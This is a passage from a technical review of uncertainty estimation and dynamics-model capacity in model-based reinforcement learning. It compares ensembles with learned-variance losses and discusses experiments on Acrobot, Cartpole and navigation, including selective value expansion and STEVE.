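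All of these methods can miss an error that the networks share. If every model in an ensemble left out walls, for example, the ensemble would not flag a rollout that went straight through one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still recommends uncertainty estimates, commonly from ensembles, as a practical response to model bias. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, state the necessary condition: disagreement is a good indicator of model error "assuming sufficient model capacity". Their agents stop a rollout when the ensemble's uncertainty gets too high. This way, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race better than a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of real experience, which is strong evidence for ensembles when the networks are large enough.

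Even the part of the error that comes from limited data is hard to estimate fully. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, compared an ordinary ensemble of 10 networks with 200 networks trained on 20 separate datasets, 10 on each. The ordinary ensemble underestimated the variance because its members shared one dataset and differed only in the randomness of training. Bootstrapping narrows this gap in principle, but in their experiments its estimates were still too low. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data.

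In language models, ensemble disagreement reveals a smaller share of the total error when the models are smaller. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the avoidable part of a model's loss into a visible part, which combining an ensemble's predictions removes, and an invisible part, which remains. Both shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. At the rates fitted to one family of models, a hundredfold increase in parameters would roughly halve the visible part and cut the invisible part to a third. Nobody has established that the same rates apply to dynamics models.

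### A loss function with a learned variance

A different approach is to train the model to predict the size of its own error. Nix and Weigend proposed the standard method in 1994. The network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$, and treats the outcome as Gaussian:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v(x)}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2v(x)}\Big).$$

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant gives the loss

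$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2v(x)} + \frac12\log v(x).$$

If $v$ is the same everywhere, minimising this loss over $\mu$ is ordinary least squares. If $v$ can vary, a high variance reduces the loss from a large error, while the logarithm penalises high variance where the model is accurate.

At a given input, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise and $b$ the difference between the predicted mean and the true one. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2+b^2$, and the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $v$ is

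$$\frac{1}{2v}-\frac{\sigma^2+b^2}{2v^2},$$

which is zero at $v=\sigma^2+b^2$. The best variance to predict is the entire expected squared error, whatever its cause.

At the obstacle on the dry floor, a prediction of 2.9 has a squared error of 0.81. If the model predicts a variance of 0.01 there, which is right for the open rows, its loss is 38.2. Raising the variance to 0.81 reduces the loss to 0.39. The model still cannot predict the collision, but the higher variance now shows where its prediction is poor.

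This works only if the variance can depend on the vertical coordinate. If it depends only on the horizontal one, the best fit is 0.09 in all ten rows, which does not single out the obstacle. The variance output needs enough capacity to locate the errors, though locating them can be easier than correcting them.

### Fitting a wavy curve with three sizes of network

Abbas and colleagues compared these methods on the function

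$$y = x+\sin(4x)+\sin(13x).$$

They drew 5,000 training inputs uniformly between −1 and 2 and added no noise. The large network had three hidden layers of 64 units, the medium one a single layer of 2,048, and the small one a single layer of 64. They tested Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble, randomised prior functions with and without bootstrapping, and learned variance. The ensembles had 10 members. Dropout switched off units with probability 0.1 and used 10 predictions. For learned variance, a separate network with 64 hidden units predicted the variance at all three model sizes.

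After 300 passes through the data, the large networks fitted the curve well. The ensemble's variance was small between −1 and 2, where the training data lay, and large outside that interval. The other methods for estimating parameter uncertainty gave the same pattern. Learned variance did not reliably indicate the lack of data outside the interval, because training had not determined its output there.

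The medium and small networks failed to fit parts of the curve. The four methods for parameter uncertainty gave low uncertainty estimates inside the training interval, even where the predictions were wrong, but learned variance was high where the errors were large. An ensemble whose members also learned variances had high variance both at the misfits and outside the data. The results were consistent across five runs and three learning rates, but the comparison relies on plots, without a numerical score.

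The experiment is less clearly about capacity than it looks. The networks used rectified linear units, each of which outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A layer of 64 can represent any connected line with 64 straight pieces across the training interval. With pieces of equal length, $h=3/64$, such a line can stay within

$$\frac{h^2}{8}\max|y''| \;\le\; \frac{(3/64)^2}{8}\times 185 \;\approx\; 0.05$$

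of the curve everywhere. An error of that size would be barely visible on plots that run from −6 to 6. The small network thus had enough units for a much better fit, and the medium one had far more than enough, so most of the visible misfit came from training. Abbas and colleagues do speak of "effective" capacity, and the failure of the ensembles is real, but it shows that networks can also agree on a wrong answer because they all train badly in the same way.

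Jiménez and colleagues found a similar pattern on another curve and attributed it to regularisation, which restrains a network during training to prevent overfitting. Where the function was hard to learn and the noise was close to zero, their ensemble predicted too much noise and its members disagreed little.

Zaheer's version of the experiment added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to outcomes between 0.4 and 0.6. Ensembles and dropout did not detect the noise, even with large networks, because all their predictions converged to the same average. Learned variance was high in the noisy interval, and with smaller networks it was also high where they fit poorly. It cannot separate noise from misfit because it estimates the sum $\sigma^2+b^2$. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) treats learned variance mainly as a sign of misspecification, which is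 possible because the study assumes noise-free data. When the data may be noisy, repeated transitions can provide a separate estimate of $\sigma^2$.

### How training a variance can go wrong

The loss for learned variance also changes the mean the model learns. Its gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu-y)/v$, so a point with high predicted variance has little influence. On the dry floor, with variances of 0.01 in the nine open rows and 0.81 at the obstacle, each open row gets 81 times as much weight as the obstacle, and the best shared prediction moves from 2.9 to 2.9986. The errors in the open rows shrink, so their best variances shrink too, which gives the obstacle even less relative weight at the next update. The model ends up almost exact in the open rows and wrong by nearly 1 at the obstacle.

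This might work well for an agent that relies less on the model at the obstacle, but it works badly if the obstacle is what the agent most needs to predict. The same process can also stop a network from learning something it has the capacity to represent. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine wave with very little noise. With squared error, it reached the best fit within 100,000 updates. With the learned-variance loss, it still had a poor fit after 10 million. It first fitted roughly a straight line and predicted high variance around it, then improved only in part of the range. Anyone who saw only the learned-variance result might conclude that the network was too small.

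On a dataset of sliding objects, the same loss made the network ignore a fraction of the transitions. Seitzer and colleagues found that these transitions were the most important ones to predict, because they captured the physical interactions.

Their remedy, $\beta$-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by $v^\beta$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients, so the gradient for the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/v^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, all points count equally, as with squared error. In their tests, $\beta=0.5$ generally gave the best compromise. With that value, an open row in the example counts 9 times as much as the obstacle instead of 81 times.

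How often this problem arises is unclear. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not see it in their experiments. Many existing methods did well when they trained until the mean converged and then used held-out data to rescale the variances. But their networks had more than enough capacity to fit the training data. A small dynamics model can't be accurate everywhere, and however long it trains, the weighting affects where it is less accurate.

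A large network, by contrast, becomes far too confident on new data once it fits every training point, including the noise, because the loss keeps falling as the predicted variances approach zero. Jordahn and colleagues avoid this by first training the mean alone, then freezing it and fitting the variance on held-out data. Their variance output uses the outputs of the network's intermediate layers, because the last layer may have discarded information that matters only for the variance. In a very small model, the intermediate layers may lack that information too. If the layers of the coordinate-by-coordinate model that predict horizontal movement never receive the vertical position, no variance fitted to their outputs can show where the obstacle is, but a separate variance network that receives the full state could.

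### Tracking the error on Acrobot

Abbas and colleagues also tested these signals while an agent was learning Acrobot, in which it has to swing a two-link arm above a bar. They trained 20 networks with only 4 hidden units each, all with learned variance, and used the average of the 20 predictions. For each coordinate of the state, the combined variance is the average learned variance plus the ensemble variance:

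$$v_{\text{comb}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} v_k + \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2.$$

They added up the values for all coordinates. At every time step they drew a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and computed the correlation between each kind of variance and the true squared error, then averaged the results over 30 runs.

As training went on, ensemble variance became less correlated with the error, presumably because the networks converged on similar predictions, while learned variance became more correlated with it. Throughout training, the combined variance was more strongly correlated with the error than either one alone. Acrobot is deterministic, so noise cannot explain why learned variance helped.

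Multiplying every variance estimate by ten would leave the correlations unchanged, so they do not show that the estimates had the right size. An agent that uses such estimates to weight its simulated targets must set their scale separately. The test also covered only real transitions from the replay buffer, not the simulated states that a rollout reaches.

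## Testing model size on Acrobot, Cartpole and a navigation task

A model can be wrong in many states without affecting how well the agent learns. To find out when a small model harms learning, Zaheer gave the same agent dynamics models of different sizes on three simple control tasks and compared its learning with DQN's. Abbas and colleagues report the same Acrobot experiment, so their paper and Zaheer's thesis are not independent evidence on that task.

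### Changing only the model

Zaheer tuned the model-free agent first. For Acrobot, Zaheer tried six step sizes, three batch sizes and three replay buffer sizes, and ran each of the 54 combinations 10 times with different random seeds. Each combination's score was the sum of the second half of its average learning curve. If the best value of any setting was at the edge of its range, Zaheer extended the range.

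Zaheer then kept DQN's best settings fixed and added a dynamics model, which turned the agent into MVE with equally weighted targets. For each model size and rollout length, Zaheer tuned only the model's learning rate, choosing from four candidates. The best version of each agent ran 30 more times with new seeds, and the published curves average these new runs. The new runs matter because the best score among several candidates is usually partly due to luck.

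The design is well suited to testing whether a model improves an agent that already works, but it can't show that a small model fails under all settings, because a step size that suits DQN may be too large for MVE. The scoring rule favours learning rates that do well late in training, so tuning for early speed would not explain MVE ending up below DQN.

The model learns alongside the agent, with one update per step on 16 stored transitions. When the model's errors mislead the agent, the agent therefore collects different data for the model to learn from. The comparison does not separate this feedback from the direct harm of the original errors.

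### Acrobot with 4 to 128 hidden units

The Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a bar. At each step, the agent applies a torque in either direction at the joint between the links, or no torque. It has to swing the free end up to one link's length above the bar. Every step gives a reward of −1, so the return is minus the number of steps in the episode. The six-dimensional state consists of the sine and cosine of each joint angle and the two angular velocities.

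Each run lasted 100,000 steps. The models had a single hidden layer of 4, 16, 64 or 128 units, and Zaheer tested rollout lengths of 2, 3 and 4. With 64 or 128 units, MVE learned somewhat faster than DQN at length 2, and the advantage grew with longer rollouts. With 4 or 16 units, MVE settled at lower returns than DQN even at length 2, and longer rollouts made its performance worse.

These results come from an agent whose value network had one hidden layer of 128 units. Zaheer repeated the sweep with three other value networks: one with a single layer of 64 units, one with two layers of 64, and one with two layers of 128. The pattern was similar each time, so it does not depend on one value network.

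Several of the alternative causes from the previous section are unlikely here, though poor training remains possible. Acrobot is deterministic and the agent sees its full state, which rules out noise and missing information. A shortage of data is also unlikely, since the larger models did well with the same number of transitions.

Even a rollout length of 2 gives the model a lot of influence. In Zaheer's pseudocode, the agent averages three targets, two of which contain simulated steps. But Zaheer gives an average target length of 1.5 for this setting, which fits two targets, one of them simulated. Either way, at least half the weight is on targets that contain simulated steps.

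The reward on Acrobot also helps narrow down the source of the harm. Every step before the goal carries the same penalty, so simulated rewards are correct even in wrongly predicted states, unless the model is wrong about when the episode ends. Other errors affect the target through the value estimate at the last simulated state, and they are not discounted because the discount factor is 1.

Four hidden units severely restrict the model on this task. With a linear output layer, the usual choice for regression, every prediction is a constant vector plus a combination of four fixed directions. All predictions therefore lie in a flat four-dimensional slice of the six-dimensional state space, but the real states do not fit into any such slice. The network cannot even copy its input, which a model needs to do approximately when the state changes little between steps.

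Talvitie and colleagues had their models predict the change in the state, so the models didn't need to copy the current state into their output. Even so, plain MVE using a model with 8 hidden units did worse than Q-learning on Acrobot.

### Cartpole and navigation

In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees or after 200 steps.

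In the navigation task, the agent moves over a unit square with walls and has to reach a block in one corner. It starts in one of four other blocks, chosen at random. Each action moves it 0.025 in one of four directions. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

For both tasks, Zaheer followed the same tuning procedure with slightly different candidate settings and again averaged 30 runs. Zaheer tested only two model sizes per task and one rollout length, 4, so these experiments cannot show whether shorter rollouts would have done less harm.

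| | Acrobot | Cartpole | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Actions | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Hidden units in the value network | Four designs | 128 | 256 |
| Hidden units in the model | 4, 16, 64, 128 | 2, 64 | 4, 64 |
| Rollout lengths | 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Smaller models compared with DQN | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Larger models compared with DQN | Faster learning | Little or no gain | Faster learning |

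The small model made the agent perform worse than DQN on both navigation and Cartpole. The 64-unit model sped up learning on navigation but made little difference on Cartpole. Zaheer writes in the text that it did not improve sample efficiency on Cartpole, but in a figure caption that it did so "only slightly". The Cartpole results are therefore evidence that a tiny model can do harm, but not that a larger one helps much.

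The result on Cartpole may have been weak because the 64-unit model was still too inaccurate, or because the value estimates were poor at the simulated states. The treatment of episode endings may also matter, because good and bad states in Cartpole differ only in how long the episode will continue.

If the pole will fall after two more steps, the correct value is $1+0.95=1.95$. If a rollout ignores the fall, the discounted rewards in a five-transition target add up to 4.52 before the bootstrapped value is added. The pseudocode doesn't check for the end of an episode during a rollout. But it doesn't check for it in real transitions either, where DQN needs to, so the check may be missing only from the write-up. A replication should stop each rollout when the episode would end.

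The navigation task resembles the earlier examples with walls. If the action enters the network as four on/off inputs, two hidden units, one for each coordinate, can represent movement over open floor exactly, which leaves a 4-unit model only two units for all the walls. When the model misses a wall, its squared error is only $0.025^2 = 0.000625$, but four simulated steps can take the agent through the wall by a tenth of the square's width.

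### The same networks with a different loss

Zaheer also ran plain MVE on Acrobot with models trained on the learned-variance loss instead of squared error. The agent ignored the predicted variances and weighted all targets equally. This was a control for a later experiment, in which the agent used those variances to weight its targets and avoided the planning failures. If the new loss had improved the models by itself, less of that later improvement could have been attributed to the weighting.

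Changing the loss did not help. Longer rollouts still lowered the performance of agents with small models, and they also lowered it for agents whose models had 64 and 128 hidden units, which had benefited from longer rollouts under squared error. Zaheer concludes that changing the loss does not produce an accurate model and that the agent still has to use the model selectively.

The control also weakens the claim that capacity alone explains the failures. With a hidden layer of 128 units, longer rollouts helped under one loss but made things worse under the other.

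The learned-variance loss could have this effect in at least two ways. First, it weights transitions unevenly, as described in the previous section. This weighting could be extreme here because Zaheer allowed variances to fall almost to $10^{-6}$, and a transition with that variance counts 10,000 times as much as one with a variance of 0.01. In a deterministic task, a large network can reach such low variances wherever it already predicts well. Second, the network has to produce the variances from the same hidden units as the mean, which leaves fewer units for predicting the next state.

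One could test the first explanation with the $\beta$-NLL loss at $\beta=1$, which removes the uneven weighting, and the second with a separate network for the variance. Whichever change restored the benefit of longer rollouts would identify the cause. The control averages only 10 runs per agent, but chance is a less likely explanation because the reversal occurs for both larger models.

Zaheer defines capacity broadly to include the training procedure, so one can still say the larger networks have too little effective capacity under the new loss. But adding hidden units would then not be the obvious remedy.

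### Tiny networks on small tasks

Abbas and colleagues deliberately use tiny networks to imitate what might happen in far more complex environments, and they acknowledge that neural networks of reasonable size can express Acrobot's dynamics. If the three actions enter as on/off inputs, the 4-unit model has 70 parameters and the 128-unit model has 2,054. The agent's replay buffer holds at least 10,000 transitions, each with a six-number state, so replacing the larger model with the smaller one would save almost no memory.

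Models of ordinary size are well above this range. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), cutting the width of the hidden layers from 256 to 32 units did not substantially affect prediction accuracy on a simple system. For a system as simple as Acrobot, adding a few dozen units avoids the problem.

A small model of a simple task is also an imperfect stand-in for a large model of a complex environment. A 4-unit model of Acrobot is wrong almost everywhere, whereas a large model of a complex environment may be accurate in most places and wrong in a few. The large model might do less harm on average, or more if its errors lie where the agent makes its most important choices. The navigation task comes closest to this pattern of errors, because its dynamics are simple except at the walls.

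All three tasks have few dimensions and deterministic dynamics, and on Acrobot the agent knew the reward function. These choices make it easier to attribute a failure to the dynamics model. In a realistic task, noisy dynamics and errors in a learned reward function would add to the model's errors, so model size might account for a smaller share of the loss in performance.

Zaheer presents the results as learning curves with standard errors and gives no table of final returns. The curves show which agents did better, but not how much model error makes planning fail. On Acrobot, the 16-unit model failed and the 64-unit model helped, so the change from failing to helping occurs somewhere between those sizes for that agent and training procedure.

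The experiments also lack an agent that plans with the true dynamics. On Acrobot and navigation, the results with larger models partly make up for this by showing that MVE can help, but nothing does so on Cartpole. The control matters because value expansion can disappoint even with a perfect model, as it did on the cheetah. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) reports that perfect dynamics bring only small gains in larger control tasks.

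### Model size in larger environments

Two studies of simulated robots support the basic finding. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) reduced the size of the model for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The agent failed completely at the smallest size when the model was trained in the standard way, which is to make the observed transitions as likely as possible.

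*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) varied the model's size on some of the hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots. Performance fell steadily as the model shrank, but it was worse than the model-free version's only when the model had fewer than 64 hidden units. The agent may have tolerated small models because only 5% of each training batch came from the model and each simulated transition was a single step from a real state.

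*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that learn from stored data on several related tasks. With small networks, the method that used a learned model did worse than its baselines in some environments, and it generally improved as the networks grew. But the experiments also varied the sizes of the value and policy networks, so the results cannot be attributed to the model's size alone.

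Planning failures also occur with models of ordinary size. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO, a Dyna-style method, on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using the same settings and model structure that had worked well on another set of tasks. On six of them, MBPO failed to improve its policy at all. Without the updates from simulated data, MBPO is identical to SAC, a model-free method, so those updates must be responsible for the failures. We can't tell from the failures alone whether a larger model would have helped.

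A larger model can predict worse when data are scarce. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained models of 26 Atari games on 100,000 stored transitions per game, as many as an Acrobot agent collects in a full run. The models had between 2 and 96 layers and from about 6 million to 300 million parameters. Prediction on held-out data improved with size in 12 games, got worse in 6, and hardly changed in another 6. In the last 2, it got worse at intermediate sizes and recovered at larger ones.

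In Amidar, one of the games where size hurt, every model with at least 4 layers fitted its training data almost perfectly, but those with 8 to 12 layers predicted held-out data best. This is a sign of overfitting, which makes the risk harder to dismiss than Neal's experiments with wider networks suggested. Kim also trained policies entirely inside models of different sizes for four games. In three of them, the model with the lower held-out error produced the better policy. In the fourth, model size affected neither prediction nor the policy.

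When Kim trained a single network on all 26 games, models with 8 layers and a width of 512 or 1,024 were too small to fit the training data. For Amidar alone, 4 layers of width 512 had been enough. Even networks with millions of parameters can therefore show model inadequacy, and whether a model is too small depends on what it has to learn. Kim trained policies only inside the single-game models, so the experiment did not measure how much the underfitted networks would harm an agent.

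In other experiments, making the model larger did not improve planning. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), increasing a model from 44 to 98 million parameters lowered its success rate at pushing a T-shaped block into place from 55% to 35%, and from 17% to 15% on a harder version of the task. In a maze, roughly tripling the size of a much smaller model lowered success from 85% to 82% on shorter routes and from 63% to 59% on longer ones. A planner that split the task into stages did far better with about the same number of parameters as the larger models.

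Better predictions may also leave the agent's reward unchanged. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared four model designs and found an eightfold gap in prediction error but no statistically detectable difference in planning reward. For one design, increasing the data from 25 to 400 episodes cut the error by a factor of 3.4, again without a change in reward. This could happen if even the least accurate model ranked the available actions well enough, or if all the models failed in the same few states that decide the outcome. Average prediction error cannot distinguish these two cases.

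## Weighting simulated targets by the model's own predicted error

To use an imperfect model only where it is accurate, an agent needs an error estimate for each simulated step, not an average over all steps. A model with a learned variance outputs such an estimate with every prediction. Abbas and colleagues used these estimates to give less weight to value targets from unreliable rollouts, a method they call selective MVE.

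### From predicted variances to weights

The agent simulates a rollout as in plain MVE. At each step $k$, the model predicts a variance for every number in the next state, and the agent adds these up to a single value $v_k$. It then adds the values along the rollout, so the target with $h$ transitions has the cumulative variance $v_{1:h}=v_1+\dots+v_h$. A softmax turns these sums into weights:

$$w_h=\frac{\exp(-v_{1:h}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp(-v_{1:j}/\tau)}.$$

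The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the weights respond to the variances. There are four targets here, with one to four transitions, because that fits the rollout lengths Zaheer reports. The pseudocode for plain MVE would give five targets.

Suppose the four steps have variances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The cumulative variances are 0.02, 0.07, 0.17 and 0.47, and the weights depend on $\tau$ as follows.

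| $\tau$ | 1 transition | 2 transitions | 3 transitions | 4 transitions | Expected rollout length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 2.33 |

The expected rollout length is $\sum_h h\,w_h$. As $\tau$ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the one-step target, the expected length falls to 1, and selective MVE becomes DQN. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become equal, and selective MVE becomes plain MVE with an expected length of 2.5.

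The first variance, 0.02, appears in all four sums and cancels, so the weights are the same whether the first transition is real or simulated. Each later step multiplies the weight by $\exp(-v_k/\tau)$. At $\tau=0.1$, a step with a variance of 0.069 gives a target half the weight of the target one step shorter. The weights can never rise with length, and even if the model predicted no error, the one-step target would still get a quarter of the weight. Selective MVE can therefore protect the agent from bad rollouts, but it cannot give long targets more weight than short ones when the agent's value estimates are less accurate than the model.

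In the earlier wall example, three simulated targets lead through the wall, and pushing becomes the greedy action once they together have about 8% of the total weight. If the other steps have no predicted variance, the step through the wall needs a predicted variance of at least $3.6\tau$ to keep the three targets below that share.

### Better results with the same small models

On Acrobot, with $\tau=0.1$, selective MVE learned faster than DQN at all four model sizes, including 4 and 16 hidden units, where plain MVE had ended up below DQN. With these two small models, selective MVE also matched DQN's final performance. The curves average 30 runs, and the results were similar with the three other value networks.

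The models with 64 and 128 units benefited too. Abbas and colleagues suggest that selection lets the agent use a model early in training, when many of its predictions are unreliable but some are already accurate.

Larger models had longer expected rollout lengths, as they should if the predicted variances reflect accuracy. For reference, Abbas and colleagues also weighted targets by the true squared error, which an ordinary agent cannot know, and found the same ordering of model sizes.

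The best temperature depended on the model. With 4 hidden units, $\tau=0.01$ brought the expected length close to 1 and made the agent indistinguishable from DQN, while $\tau=1$ let in enough bad rollouts to do harm. With 128 units, even $\tau=0.01$ allowed useful planning, but learning was noticeably slower with $\tau=1$ than with $\tau=0.1$.

Cartpole and navigation needed much lower temperatures. With a 2-unit model on Cartpole, performance improved as Zaheer lowered $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.0001, and eventually exceeded DQN's. With a 4-unit model on navigation, the agent learned quickly and reached a stable final performance only at $\tau=0.00001$.

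The size of the errors explains much of this. A navigation model that misses a wall makes a squared error of 0.000625. Even if it predicts exactly that variance, the step reduces the weight by only 0.6% at $\tau=0.1$, compared with 99.8% at $\tau=0.0001$. The best $\tau$ was lower still, perhaps because a small network spreads the variance at a wall over the open floor nearby and so predicts too little at the wall.

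### Why selection differs from shorter rollouts

Selective MVE does not seem to work only because it relies less on the model overall. In Zaheer's test with the 16-unit model on Acrobot, selective MVE had an expected length of roughly 1.6 and learned faster than DQN. Plain MVE with a maximum length of 2 used the model slightly less, with an average length of 1.5, yet it learned no faster than DQN and ended with worse performance.

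Very different weightings can have the same average length. If 60% of transitions get a length of 1 and the rest get the full 2.5, the average is also 1.6, but the agent ignores the model for most transitions and uses it fully for the others. Plain MVE at 1.5 puts half the weight on a simulated target for every transition, even when the model is wrong.

The two agents trained their models on different losses, which could explain part of the difference between them. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the learned-variance loss did not help plain MVE. A better-controlled test would compute the weights as usual and then shuffle them among the transitions in each batch. Shuffling would keep the model, loss and expected length the same and remove only the match between weights and transitions.

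### STEVE: weighting by disagreement

Stochastic ensemble value expansion (STEVE), which Buckman and colleagues introduced in 2018, already weighted targets of different lengths. It trains four dynamics models, four reward functions and four action-value functions. Each combination of one model, one reward function and one action-value function gives a value for a simulated target, so each target length has up to 64 values. The agent computes the mean and variance of the values at each length, then weights each mean in inverse proportion to its variance.

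These weights come from the expected squared error of the weighted average. If the errors of the targets are independent, that error is

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\text{Bias}_i\Big)^2+\sum_i w_i^2\,\text{Var}_i.$$

Buckman and colleagues could not find a reliable way to estimate the biases, so they dropped the first term. Minimising the second term, with weights that add up to 1, makes $w_i\text{Var}_i$ the same for every target, which gives the inverse-variance rule.

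The missing term is the one that matters for a model that is too small. Take the wall example again, with a correct one-step target of 0.818 and a single simulated target of 0.923. Suppose the value functions disagree somewhat about the one-step target, with a variance of 0.0004, while all the models predict a way through the wall and the simulated target has a variance of only 0.0001. STEVE gives the simulated target 80% of the weight. The average is 0.902, well above the 0.826 for going round, so the agent pushes against the wall. With the bias included, the best weight would be

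$$\frac{0.0004}{0.0004+0.0001+0.105^2}\approx 0.035,$$

which is low enough for the agent to choose correctly.

STEVE did well in a test with random model errors. In a chain of 101 states with a single action, Buckman and colleagues gave the agent a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time. Plain MVE's value estimates diverged, whereas STEVE's converged to the correct values about twice as fast as those learned without a model. Random jumps usually lead to different states in different rollouts, so they produce disagreement between the rollouts.

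On simulated robots, STEVE needed about a tenth as much experience as model-free methods, and it was the only method in the comparison to make significant progress on the hardest tasks within five million frames. Buckman and colleagues also ran a version with the same ensembles but equal weights. It learned quickly at first, but the model-free baseline then overtook it. This suggests that the weighting helps, though they ran this version only twice.

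On most tasks, targets with simulated steps got about half of the total weight. On Humanoid, a robot whose state has 376 numbers, that share dropped almost immediately. Buckman and colleagues interpret this as STEVE ceasing to rely on a model of an environment too complex to learn. But the gains over the baselines were largest on tasks like Humanoid, which is odd if the agent hardly used the model there. No variant kept the four value functions without the model, so averaging several value estimates may account for part of the gain. The model may still have helped, because longer rollouts made STEVE more sample-efficient even on Humanoid, where the model was inaccurate.

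### Learned variance against ensemble variance

Zaheer compared the two signals directly by replacing the learned variance in selective MVE with the variance of five networks' predictions, leaving the weighting rule unchanged. This version measures disagreement about the next state, whereas STEVE measures disagreement about the value target.

| Task and model size | Learned variance | Variance of five networks |
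|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 4 units | Faster than DQN at $\tau=0.1$ | Conflicting reports |
| Cartpole, 2 units | Better than DQN at the lowest $\tau$ | No noticeable gain from lowering $\tau$ |
| Cartpole, 64 units | Better than DQN and plain MVE, except at $\tau=0.01$, where it matched them | No better than DQN or plain MVE at any $\tau$ |
| Navigation, 4 units | Fast and stable at the lowest $\tau$ | Better than plain MVE, but with less consistent gains from lowering $\tau$ |

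The sources disagree about Acrobot. According to Zaheer's thesis, the ensemble version also learned faster than DQN and avoided planning failures, but according to Abbas and colleagues, it kept up with learned variance early in training and then consistently collapsed. Both report five networks, $\tau=0.1$, four-step rollouts and the same candidate learning rates, so the published settings do not explain the difference. The collapse fits the finding that ensemble variance became less correlated with the true error as training went on. Anyone who relies on an ensemble of small networks should therefore check it late in training as well as early.

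Zaheer also found that the ensemble version improved as the number of networks rose from two to five. This may be because more networks gave better variance estimates, or because they added capacity, since the average of five networks with 4 hidden units each is a network with 20. If the rollouts used that average, the agent planned with a larger model than the learned-variance agent did. The five networks have 350 parameters in total, about as many as a single network with 21 or 22 hidden units.

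On Cartpole, the expected rollout length of the ensemble version stopped falling as Zaheer lowered the temperature $\tau$. At $\tau=0.0001$, a step keeps more than half its weight only if its variance is below 0.00007. The five networks must therefore have agreed almost perfectly on many transitions, even though the model had just two hidden units. Lowering $\tau$ further would not have helped the agent identify which of these predictions were wrong.

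The results for the 64-unit model on Cartpole are more evidence that the choice of transitions matters, as well as the length. At $\tau=0.0001$, the ensemble version had an expected length between those of the learned-variance version at $\tau=0.001$ and $\tau=0.0001$, but it did worse than both. It used the model about as much, but for the wrong transitions. However, the differences on this task are limited evidence, because learned variance beat the baselines at temperatures above and below 0.01 but not at 0.01 itself, and nothing in the method would explain the dip.

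Learned variance, by contrast, is unreliable where the agent has no data. Zaheer left combining the two signals in a selective planner for future work.

### The cost of choosing a temperature

The best temperatures for the three tasks differ by a factor of 10,000, so knowing a good value for one task doesn't help much in choosing one for another. Tuning the temperature also takes real experience. On Cartpole, Zaheer tried four temperatures with each of four model learning rates and ran each combination 10 times for 100,000 steps, a total of 16 million steps per model size. The learning curves do not include these steps, which matters if the model is meant to save real experience.

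Part of the difficulty is that the variance depends on the units of the state. If an angle is in degrees instead of radians, its variance is about 3,300 times as large. Multiplying every number in the state by 10 multiplies all the variances by 100, and a temperature 100 times as high restores the original weights. But if only one number changes scale, no temperature can restore them, because that number's variance now makes up a larger or smaller share of the sum. In standard Acrobot, the sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1, while the angular velocities can reach about 13 and 28 radians per second. Without rescaling, errors in velocity probably dominate the sum.

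Dividing each number by its standard deviation in the replay buffer removes the dependence on units. But a small error in one number can still change the value target more than a large error in another, so the variance does not measure how harmful an error is. Zaheer names this as a limitation and proposes variances that reflect the error in the target.

The temperature also has a practical lower limit. Zaheer added $10^{-6}$ to each predicted variance for numerical stability, so a simulated step on navigation has a total variance of at least 0.000002. At $\tau=0.00001$, a step with this minimum variance keeps 82% of its weight. At a temperature 100 times lower, it would keep almost none, and the agent would reject every rollout, however accurate the model was.

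Noise also lowers a step's weight, even when the model predicts as well as possible. On the slippery floor, the best possible prediction has a variance of 0.36, so at $\tau=0.1$ the step keeps less than 3% of its weight. Rejecting the step may still be right for an expectation model, because the average of two outcomes can be a state that never occurs, but an agent whose model samples outcomes would be discarding correct simulations.

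### Stopping and filtering rollouts

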